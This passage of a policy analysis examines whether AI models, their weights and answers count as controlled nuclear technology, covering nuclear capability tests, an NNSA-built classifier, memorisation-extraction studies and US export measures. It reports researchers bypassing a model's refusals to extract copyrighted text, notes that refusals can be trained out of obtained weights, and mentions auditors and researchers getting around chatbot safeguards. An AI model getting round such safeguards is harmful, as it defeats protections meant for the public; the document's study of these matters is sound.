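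A judge would also need a rule for text that can be extracted from a model only with great effort. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a commentary on the two rulings, suggests that a copy exists only when people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. If export control used this test, it would cover a procedure that the model supplies in answer to an ordinary question, but not one that a specialist could extract only with unusual techniques. That seems too lenient, since a weapons programme might well employ such a specialist.

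Copyright protects the way an author expressed something, while export control covers the information itself. If a model explains a confidential procedure from a manual entirely in its own words, the manual's author may have no copyright claim, but the explanation can still be technical data. The London finding that weights hold only learned patterns therefore wouldn't end an export case, because a pattern learned from a thousand maintenance records might be the specific information someone needs to repair a listed pump.

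The difference can also help the developer. A court may treat a song lyric as a copy even if a few words are wrong, but an export official with proof that a model has memorised most of a manual's wording would still have to check whether the important parts were correct.

The rulings also do not treat a whole model as a copy of all its training data. GEMA won on nine lyrics that it had identified and tested. For Models A and B, a government would similarly have to identify particular controlled passages and show that the model could produce them. Copyright owners know which works to test for, but a licensing officer often would not know which controlled documents to look for.

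The Munich court also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, liable for the answers, reasoning that the company had decisive influence over what the models produced. The ruling supports treating the developer of a closed model as the exporter of its answers, at least when a simple question is enough to get the controlled text. It gives less support when an expert user has supplied drawings and steered the model through a long session.

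American courts have said less about what weights contain. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 copyright case brought by authors, the judge did not analyse whether the weights were copies, according to Taylor Wessing, and considered memorisation only as a possible threat to the market for the books. An American court hearing an export case about weights would have to work out what they contain largely for itself, probably with help from experts who had tested the model.

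## What tests show about models' nuclear knowledge

Whether an AI model is controlled depends partly on what nuclear information it can provide. A licensing officer would want to know whether its answers are specific enough to help with a listed item, and whether the same information was already public. Developers and researchers have tested models' nuclear knowledge mainly to see whether a model could help someone build a weapon or do useful engineering, so each kind of test covers only part of what the officer would need to know.

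| Kind of test | Is the information specific? | Does it concern a listed item? | Was it already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-risk tests | Yes, if experts grade the detail | Unclear, because results cover weapons as a whole | Usually unknown |
| Classifier for nuclear conversations | No | Only roughly, by subject | No |
| Nuclear engineering questions | Partly | Yes, if the questions are about reactors or fuel-cycle plants | Often, because the questions come from open sources |
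| Recovery of training text | Yes, if the recovered passage is specific | Depends on the document | Yes, because the tester knows the document |

### Tests of weapons risk

AI companies publish most of their safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model, but the cards contain very little about nuclear risks. Anthropic runs no nuclear tests of its own, according to its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). It relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA has evaluated Anthropic's models since 2024, but it gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results. The nuclear section of the card is one paragraph, while the biological section describes many tests and gives their scores.

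Later documents contain even less about nuclear risks. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund note that the company removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation, and suggest that it may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) included thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear ones. In September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, whose contents list has no nuclear section either. These omissions are not evidence that the models know less about nuclear matters than before.

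OpenAI has described its nuclear tests in more detail, but the descriptions are older. Its system cards from late 2024 and early 2025 covered two sets of multiple-choice questions, one with 222 questions and one with 87, which the company wrote using unclassified material. OpenAI warned that a full assessment would need classified information it did not have. In April 2025, it moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it routinely tracks to a list of subjects for further research.

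Google groups nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones under a single threshold. Its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model's information in this area was accurate and sometimes usable, but generally not complete or detailed enough to help an attacker much. It is unclear whether that was true of the nuclear answers in particular.

There is even less evidence on open-weight models, although results for them matter more because nobody can recall the weights after release. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible to find out what a hostile user could achieve, but only in biology and cybersecurity. WMDP, a public question set that researchers often use to test models for dangerous knowledge, covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but has no nuclear questions.

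#### Help to a user, from an unknown source

Even a full set of nuclear results might not help a licensing officer much, because most of these tests measure "uplift", or how much more a person can do with the model than without it. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's lower threshold was significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making and using a weapon. Its higher threshold was substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. Both thresholds were relative to the tools available in 2023.

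Uplift is a sensible measure of danger, but an export licence depends on other facts. A model could give a beginner a lot of uplift by explaining published material clearly, without supplying any controlled technology. Another model could contain a confidential procedure for maintaining a reactor component and give no uplift towards a weapon.

The scale expert testers used for Mythos 5.1 is closer to the legal test. They scored the model's help with chemical and biological scenarios from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 1 meant a basic synthesis of published work, and 2 meant "specific, actionable information" that saves an expert time. The biologists gave a median score of 2. Two of the chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

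If nuclear experts used the same scale, a score of 2 or more would be decent evidence that the answers were specific. It would not show that the information was unpublished, since an obscure public report can be very specific. The testers grade a plan as a whole and don't trace each statement to a document. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, people generally had web search and research tools, so some of the information may have come from a website during the session and not from the model's weights.

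The chemists disagreed widely, which suggests that a licensing authority might get a different opinion from each expert it asked. The testers also recorded errors of a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. An authority would therefore have to check whether a model's answer was correct as well as how detailed it was.

Government auditors have tested chatbots' safeguards more directly. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This is a serious failure of the safeguards, but it is weak evidence for export control because a viable attack plan need not contain technology for any item on the nuclear lists.

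#### What secrecy hides

Testers have good reasons to keep nuclear results secret. The people best able to grade a model's answers hold security clearances, and their grades could reveal secrets. If the NNSA published which questions a model had answered correctly, anyone could ask the model those questions and trust the answers. The nuclear risk group at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, will publish material only after careful review by experts, according to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*.

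Outsiders therefore cannot conclude much from the silence. The public record would look the same whether the NNSA found that the models provide nothing beyond what is in textbooks or found something alarming and helped to fix it. Anthropic released its models after the tests, which suggests that nobody found a problem they considered unmanageable. But that evidence concerns weapons, not the ordinary reactor technology that makes up much of the Trigger List.

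It is also unclear how much testing has continued. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that a presidential memorandum had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings. In late February 2026, however, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) said the dispute might affect the joint nuclear work.

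Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, find relatively little systematic research on whether language models could help nuclear weapons spread, so they built a simple mathematical model. It subtracts the world's ability to detect a secret nuclear programme from a state's ability to hide one. They set detection at 50 and hiding at 20 to begin with, so the result starts at −30, in the detectors' favour. In their simulations, a state's ability to hide a programme grows smoothly with AI, fastest at first, while detection improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis.

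The starting numbers are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to structure analysis, not a prediction, so a licensing officer couldn't use it as evidence of what any particular model knows. More usefully, they argue that companies train models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for that, and that some competence in nuclear engineering comes with it. If so, a developer could remove every nuclear document from the training data and still end up with a model that gives specific answers about listed items, because its weights would encode general ability more than stored text.

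### The classifier for nuclear questions

The only detailed figures from the NNSA's work with Anthropic concern a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into categories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its launch on 21 August 2025. The classifier is meant to distinguish people who may be trying to develop a nuclear weapon from people asking about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

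Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier. NNSA staff first spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs, at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which turned it into the classifier. Because the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share customers' conversations, they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from examples the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then made corrections and repeated the process.

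In this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a missed weapons prompt. It missed 5.2 per cent of the weapons prompts, which came to 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been about weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300, which would mean only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of 80.

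The false-alarm rate matters a great deal in real use, where, unlike in the test, harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. If 100 in every million nuclear conversations were about building a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, someone would have to find those 95 among about 10,000 false alarms.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic applied it to some of its real traffic. When tensions rose in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic has published no error rates for real traffic, and they would be hard to calculate because nobody knows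 how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

For export control, the classifier is most relevant to the catch-all, since a flag gives the developer some evidence of a customer's purpose. It is a poor guide to whether an answer is controlled technology. A detailed repair procedure for a reactor's main coolant pump could well be Trigger List technology, but the classifier should let a conversation about it through as a discussion of nuclear energy. A vague question about how bombs work might be flagged even though the answer contains nothing specific. A developer that blocked every flagged conversation could therefore still need export licences for unflagged ones.

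Some critics doubt that the classifier protects anything. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*. Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to protect.

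In export terms, this is close to an argument that everything in the model is in the public domain. Anthropic's September system card gives it some support. Anthropic says there that its web crawler does not access pages that require a password or sign-in, which would exclude many of the documents that fail the British test for public information. But the training data also included private datasets, which the card does not list, and text on an open website may have been leaked.

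Khlaaf's argument is weaker for new information that a model derives by correcting or combining public sources. The NNSA's unpublished results might show how well current models do this in nuclear engineering. In the chemical and biological tests, Mythos 5.1 was good at synthesising literature but rarely came up with new ideas.

### Questions about nuclear engineering

Academic researchers have tested models on civilian nuclear engineering and published the results. These tests are closer to what the Trigger List covers than weapons tests are, because many of them concern reactors and fuel.

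An early example is NuclearQA, a set of 100 questions that specialists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote in 2023. The models tested did poorly, but they are now obsolete, so their scores don't show how current models would do. The test's design is still useful because experts wrote the questions by hand and graded the answers, and a licensing authority would need that sort of expert judgement. However, a correct answer to an exam question is usually general knowledge, so it is neither specific to a listed item nor secret.

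Almeldein and colleagues (2025) describe a more realistic exercise at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Fourteen teams of researchers spent a day using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on their own problems in fission and fusion, such as automating reactor simulations and planning experiments. The models were good at surveying literature, finding gaps in research and planning work. They had trouble with new materials, advanced simulation code and details that needed an expert to check.

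On that evidence, general models in early 2025 did best on public or general information and worst on specific details, which suggests that few of their answers would have been controlled technology. But the exercise was a one-day workshop without a comparison group, and models have improved a great deal since. An expert who can spot and correct a model's mistakes may also get specific help from it that a beginner could not.

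Anwar and colleagues (2025) built something like Model D, the model trained only on published nuclear documents. They trained a very small language model from scratch on a public textbook about CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. The model learned the specialised vocabulary, but its sentences were sometimes incoherent. A company would get much better results by training a capable general model further on nuclear documents. Still, the experiment shows that a model can deal only with listed items and be no use to anyone who wants to build them.

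### Recovering training text from weights

Unlike the tests discussed so far, memorisation experiments can show whether a model's weights are a recording of a particular document, because the researcher starts with a known text and checks whether the model reproduces it. The Munich court relied on such evidence when it found that song lyrics were fixed in OpenAI's models.

Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, tested models on whole books. They gave a model a passage of about 50 word fragments and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then repeated this throughout the book. Because they had the weights, they could compute this probability directly instead of generating thousands of answers.

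The results varied widely from book to book. For 42 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing the next passage word for word. The figure was 0.13 per cent for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Most of the books had figures closer to that of *Sandman Slim* than to that of *Harry Potter*.

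A second experiment, by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues in January 2026, tested closed models, whose weights the researchers did not have. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 about 70 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96 per cent after the researchers bypassed its refusals. GPT-4.1 produced 4 per cent and then refused to continue.

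GPT-4.1 may have memorised more of the book than its low figure indicates, because the test cannot detect memorised text when the model refuses to produce it. This matters if the weights are to be exported. A closed model may contain a confidential procedure that it never outputs to its customers, and someone who obtains the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

A model's weights can store only a small part of its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and estimated that they could memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could store about 32 gigabytes, but developers train models of that size on tens of thousands of gigabytes of text. The estimate comes from much smaller models and may not hold exactly for large ones.

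How much of a text a model memorises depends largely on how often it was trained on that text. Famous novels appear on the internet many times, in full and in quotations. A leaked plant manual that appeared once in the training data of Model A or B, the two general models, would be much less likely to be memorised in full. The developer of Model C, by contrast, might train it repeatedly on a few thousand pages of the same plant's procedures, which is close to ideal for memorisation. The case for treating weights as technical data is therefore much stronger for Model C, though these experiments used novels rather than maintenance manuals.

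These methods can also overstate or understate what a model knows. Manuals contain standard warnings and phrases that a model could predict without having seen the manual. A tester can check for this by running the same passages through a similar model that was never trained on the manual. A search for exact wording also misses procedures that the model can explain correctly in its own words, and export controls cover those explanations too.

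It also matters how much of the document the tester has to supply. If a model completes a procedure only when given the preceding 50 tokens (word fragments), a foreign customer without the manual may never extract it. That result would bear mainly on whether the company may send the weights abroad. If the model gives the procedure in response to an ordinary question about the pump, a customer doesn't need the manual, so the result would also bear on whether the company may send the model's answers abroad.

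The developer of Model C could run all of these checks before applying for a licence, because it has both the weights and the documents. A plant owner or a government laboratory could download Model A's weights and test them against its own confidential files without telling anyone. Testing Model B this way would be riskier, because each prompt would send part of a confidential document to the developer's servers.

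## How governments have controlled AI models, and proposals for the nuclear lists

Governments' actions on AI models are evidence of how officials read their own export rules, because a government that thought its existing lists already covered a model could simply enforce them. The United States has used export rules against AI models twice, in January 2025 and June 2026. Both times it acted through the Commerce Department, although the Energy Department handles most nuclear know-how.

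### The 2025 rule on model weights

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created a new list entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send these weights to any foreign country, including allies. Officials would consider the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to.

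The entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. It exempted published weights, and it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. A developer could therefore escape the control by publishing its model's weights, as it could under the public-domain exemption in the nuclear rules.

The bureau classified model weights as technology, under the code 4E091. In the American list, the first digit is the category, here computers, and the letter is the type of item, with D for software and E for technology. The bureau described AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations" and weights as the numerical parameters that training adjusts. In January 2020, it controlled a program for training neural networks to recognise objects in aerial and satellite images, and classified that program as software. These classifications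 fit the view that bare weights are data, while a package of weights and code that a customer can run is software.

4E091 gives some support to the argument that weights can be technology under the nuclear lists, because a major supplier government did not treat the fact that weights are only a table of numbers as an obstacle. The harder part of the definition, which the Commerce Department's rules share with the NSG's, is the link to a particular item. The bureau named the weights directly, so it did not have to show which item they would help anyone make, but a nuclear licensing officer still would.

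Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Nobody had to obtain a licence under 4E091, so no decisions show how officials would have applied it.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order led the company to switch both models off for everyone. Officials call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. It tells one company, usually in private, that it needs a licence for something it could otherwise export freely.

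The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a Commerce regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

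The underlying worry was hacking. An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Nothing published about the letter suggests that nuclear information played any part.

The legal grounds fit the order awkwardly, because a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries became the basis for a licence requirement covering every foreigner. Mayer Brown also points out that the letter did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. Four members of the House of Representatives asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the statute requires before officials identify an emerging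 technology. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

The department also treated access over the internet as a "release" of the model. The bureau had taken the opposite position on cloud software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies had relied on those opinions since.

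The Harvard Law Review essay also compares models with ordinary programs. Under the Commerce rules, showing a controlled program's source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. Providing the compiled version that a computer runs does not, even though an engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct source code from it. The department might argue that access to a model is different because customers can ask it millions of questions and train a rival model on the answers, as Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do. But if the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make providing a compiled program an export, it is hard to see why it should make providing access to a model one.

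This dispute matters less for individual answers, which can be controlled technology in their own right. The letter made no claim about them.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. By then Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

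An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide, much as an unconditional licence ended the Dutch influenza case.

| | Entry 4E091 (2025) | Letter to Anthropic (2026) | NSG lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason a model is controlled | At least 10^26 operations in training | It is one of two named models | It contains technology for a listed item, or is software made for one |
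| Nuclear content | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Decisive |
| Published weights | Exempt | Not at issue, since both models were closed | Exempt, though the first release may need a licence in some countries |
| Use over the internet | Not covered | Covered | Depends on national law |
| Period of application | None, because rescission came before the compliance date | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Continuing |

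### Whether the old lists left models out

Some evidence suggests that governments wrote new rules because the old lists did not cover AI models. The bureau called 4E091 a new control and did not present it as a clarification of an existing entry. The House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if everyone agreed that the controls already covered it. NSG members similarly rewrote the definition of technology in 1995 when they wanted it to cover an engineer's advice.

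But the two American measures targeted the general capabilities of powerful models. Entry 4E091 would have covered a very large model trained on nothing about reactors. It would have missed a small version of Model C, the closed model trained on unpublished plant data, even if that data included an enrichment company's manufacturing files. An official who wanted to control nuclear information would probably not have chosen the amount of computing as the test. The United States could therefore adopt these measures without conceding that nuclear export rules had never applied to models.

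The bureau's reasons in 2025 also emphasized chemical and biological risks over nuclear ones. It cited an intelligence assessment that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and its example was a model that is trained on chemical or biological data, gives protocols and helps with troubleshooting.

Lutnick's choice of legal ground in 2026 is stronger evidence. He cited the provision on military intelligence. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) discusses the department's power to inform a company that it needs a licence because of a connection with weapons of mass destruction, and the Commerce rules contain such a power specifically for nuclear uses. That nuclear provision would have been the obvious one to cite if officials had been worried about nuclear knowledge in the models. The department may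 have found no nuclear risk, or may not have looked for one.

The Energy Department, not the Commerce Department, interprets the Part 810 rules on nuclear technology and assistance. It could decide that a closed model's advice on a foreign reactor is "assistance" without contradicting anything the Commerce Department has done. Energy officials took part in the study behind the 2025 rule, but that study was about advanced AI as a whole.

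The explanation based on general capability therefore fits the facts better. American practice suggests that officials regard weights more as technology than as software, and that in 2025 they knew of no Commerce entry that covered the weights of general models (Models A and B). It provides almost no evidence about whether Model C is already controlled.

However, the letter to Anthropic shows the risk of relying too heavily on careful readings of the text. When officials became worried about a model, they stretched their existing powers instead of waiting for a new list entry, and a government alarmed by a model's nuclear knowledge might do the same. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

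### The NSG's public record on AI

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has made no comparable move. Its slides for the 2026 review conference do not mention AI. According to the slides, the group's 2025 amendment to the turboexpander entry changed the temperature range and added helium.

*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), given to the same conference in May 2026, describes the group's work since 2022. In 2023 members discussed how to raise awareness in industry and universities. In 2024 they finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practices, and concluded that the related rules needed no change. In 2025 they held a seminar with African states. The statement does not mention AI either, and nor do the published statement from the 2025 plenary or the history of the group that members updated for the conference. In June 2026 the news list on the Nuclear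 Suppliers Group's home page had no item on AI.

This silence does not settle whether AI models are controlled, so neither developers nor licensing officers can cite it as proof either way. Members meet in confidence and may have discussed AI models at length. They may think the current definition of technology is adequate, or disagree so much that nobody has pressed the point.

Other export control groups have been a little more open about new technology. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on chemical and biological items, met in Paris in June 2026. In a statement, its chair reported that the group discussed the proliferation risks of emerging technologies, apparently including AI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026). The group may be more open simply because there is more public evidence about what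 models can do in biology.

The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* finds that diplomats discussing emerging technologies at Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings have focused overwhelmingly on military applications, such as AI in nuclear command systems.

### Changing or explaining the lists

A government that wanted clearer rules could ask the NSG to add an explanatory note on AI. The lists already have similar notes, such as the one warning that plants for separating medical isotopes resemble enrichment plants. The new note might state that weights are technical data if someone can recover controlled information from them, and that a general ability to reason about engineering is not technical data. It could also settle whether a model's answer assembled from public documents is public. Model C's developer would then get the same decision in every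 member country, and developers of general models would have less to worry about.

The difficulty is in defining "recover". As with the copyright rulings, a test based on ordinary questions would be too lenient, but a test based on anything a specialist might extract could bring a general model under control because of one leaked page. Members would have to agree on both the principle and the testing method, but they could put the principle in the note and the method in a good-practice paper, which would be easier to revise.

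Governments that think model weights fall outside the definition might also object that such a note, though presented as a clarification, would add a new control, and their courts might agree. The 1995 change of definition supports their view.

A new list entry would be more transparent in this respect. It could cover models that a developer has knowingly trained on unpublished technology for listed items. Naming the weights directly, as 4E091 does, would end the argument over whether they are technology, software or neither. The test would also be fairly easy to apply, because the developer has the documents and knows where they came from. Limiting the entry to knowing use would protect a developer whose web crawler had picked up a leaked manual while collecting training data for a general model.

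Such an entry would cover some harmless models. Memorisation experiments suggest that a model seldom keeps the exact wording of a text it saw only once, so a model briefly trained on a controlled manual might contain very little of it. The entry could exempt a model if competent testers with full access to the weights failed to recover anything controlled. That exemption would be expensive to use, and a failed search could not fully prove that the model contains nothing controlled. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the controlled documents in a separate database that the model consults, instead of training on them. This would also help export control, because a company can cut off a customer's access to a database much more easily than it can remove a manual from weights.

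The entry would also miss models that can work out sensitive details without having been trained on them. Allison and Herzog argue that nuclear competence comes with general ability, and a rule based on training data would not cover competence gained that way. A computing threshold like the one in 4E091 would cover it, but only by controlling every large model, including those used for tax returns and translation.

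Testing each model's nuclear abilities would measure the danger more directly. But governments would keep the scores and probably the questions secret, so a developer might not know whether its own model was on the list. This is a serious drawback because export control depends on exporters classifying their own products before they apply for a licence.

An entry for models trained on controlled data would have a modest practical effect, since there is already a good case that Model C's weights are technology if the model can reproduce its training documents. The main benefit would be legal certainty, which would help a reactor company decide whether to build such a model but may not justify a long negotiation.

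### Acting without a new entry

National authorities could explain how existing rules apply to a model's answers without asking the NSG. The US Energy Department has published an answer on seminars based on public documents, and could do the same for chatbots. It could explain whether a long conversation counts as one transfer, which subjects need extra care, and what a developer should do after discovering that a model has given out controlled information. It could promise not to penalise developers who follow the guidance. Such guidance would help with Models B and C, whose developers supply the answers, but not with Model A.

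Publishing detailed guidance is risky, because a weapons programme could use a list of the questions a model must not answer to learn what to ask. Officials could avoid this by giving developers the guidance privately, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did with its warning signs for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. But this favours large American companies that officials know and trust. Small or foreign developers would have only the public guidance.

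Governments could instead rely on the catch-all control, which needs no change to the lists because it depends on the customer's intentions. Officials can act quickly by this kind of route, as the letter to Anthropic showed when the two models went offline almost at once. A similar letter about one suspicious institute could stop a developer from installing a model there without affecting the developer's other customers.

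The same episode shows why people distrust the method. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through open rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so under a statute with a transparent process.

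These complaints are much stronger against a worldwide order than against a letter about one customer. Secrecy is also easier to defend when it protects intelligence about a weapons programme. The catch-all therefore works well for the cases it was designed for, but it is a poor substitute for deciding whether to control a type of model.

Mayer Brown suggests a more open alternative for the United States. The Commerce Department could publish technical criteria in 0Y521, a temporary holding category for items not yet on any list. All developers would then know which models concern the government, and officials would have time to seek agreement from other countries. For nuclear knowledge, though, the department would again have to describe in public the information it did not want a model to contain.

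Finally, governments could leave the matter to secrecy law and developers' own safeguards. One reason to do so is that neither NSG list has an entry for a complete nuclear weapon, so the most dangerous information already falls under secrecy law in countries that have it. Another is that filters can check every answer a closed model gives, which no licensing office could do. Ordinary export rules would still apply when a company sold a model like C to a known customer.

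This approach leaves gaps, because secrecy law generally does not cover a company's unclassified procedures for reactor components. Developers also choose their own safeguards and can change them, as Anthropic did when it removed nuclear risks from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Safeguards can also fail, and the letter to Anthropic followed a report that researchers had got around them. A government that relies on filters alone has no say when a company weakens them, so it would at least need to require developers to report what safeguards they have and how well they work.

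### Weights that are already public

None of these measures can recall weights that people have already downloaded. An amended list would apply to later transfers, but the public-domain exemption would still cover most of them.

This weakens the case for restricting closed general models as well. The four House members asked the Commerce Department whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities as the two Anthropic models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment from July 2026 that partly answers this, for hacking only. It tested Kimi K3, a very large model whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the full weights that month. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared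 with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

So open-weight models were behind closed ones, but not by enough to make restrictions on closed models effective for long. Entry 4E091 sensibly exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer models as open ones improved. A nuclear rule for general models would need something similar, or licensing officers would refuse permission for models no better than those anyone could download for free.

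The argument does not apply to Model C. Nobody outside the company has its plant data, so a free model cannot simply replace Model C, and a licence requirement remains useful until someone publishes the weights or the documents. This is a good reason to limit any new entry to models trained on controlled data and exclude general ones.

### Agreement among 48 governments

Any note or entry would need the consent of every NSG member, including Russia and China. Members can agree on small technical matters, as the turboexpander amendment shows. They might treat a narrow entry for models trained on controlled plant data as another such matter, because every member has companies with secrets to protect. A broad entry would be much harder to agree on, because it would affect competition between American and Chinese AI companies.

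*Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) identifies China as the NSG member that has aligned itself most with developing countries' criticism of the group. China's government has warned that using export controls as a geopolitical tool could undermine peaceful cooperation. After the United States cut off foreign users of two leading models overnight, Chinese diplomats would probably see an American proposal on AI as such a use of export controls.

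The United States and China might still agree to leave open-weight models uncontrolled. Chinese companies now lead in these models, and the American rule of 2025 exempted published weights. If the NSG ever reaches consensus on AI, it will probably not restrict models like A.

Governments could adopt the same wording in their national laws without waiting for the whole group to decide. Several did this in 2024 for quantum computers and some chip-making equipment, when agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement had become difficult with Russia as a member. But a company in a country that had not adopted the wording could sell the same kind of model without a licence.

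Many developing countries have a more basic objection to the NSG, which they regard as a cartel that denies them technology. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and "scientific and technological information". Members of the Non-Aligned Movement want universal agreements negotiated by all states. Their position has gained ground at the United Nations. According to Maletta and colleagues, the General Assembly adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on peaceful uses in 2021, 2022 and 2024, with increasing support.

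AI models strengthen the objection in one way. A country with few nuclear engineers has more to gain from a model that can explain a fault or check a safety calculation than a country with thousands of engineers. Restricting such models would therefore harm the first country more, even if its reactors were under full IAEA inspection.

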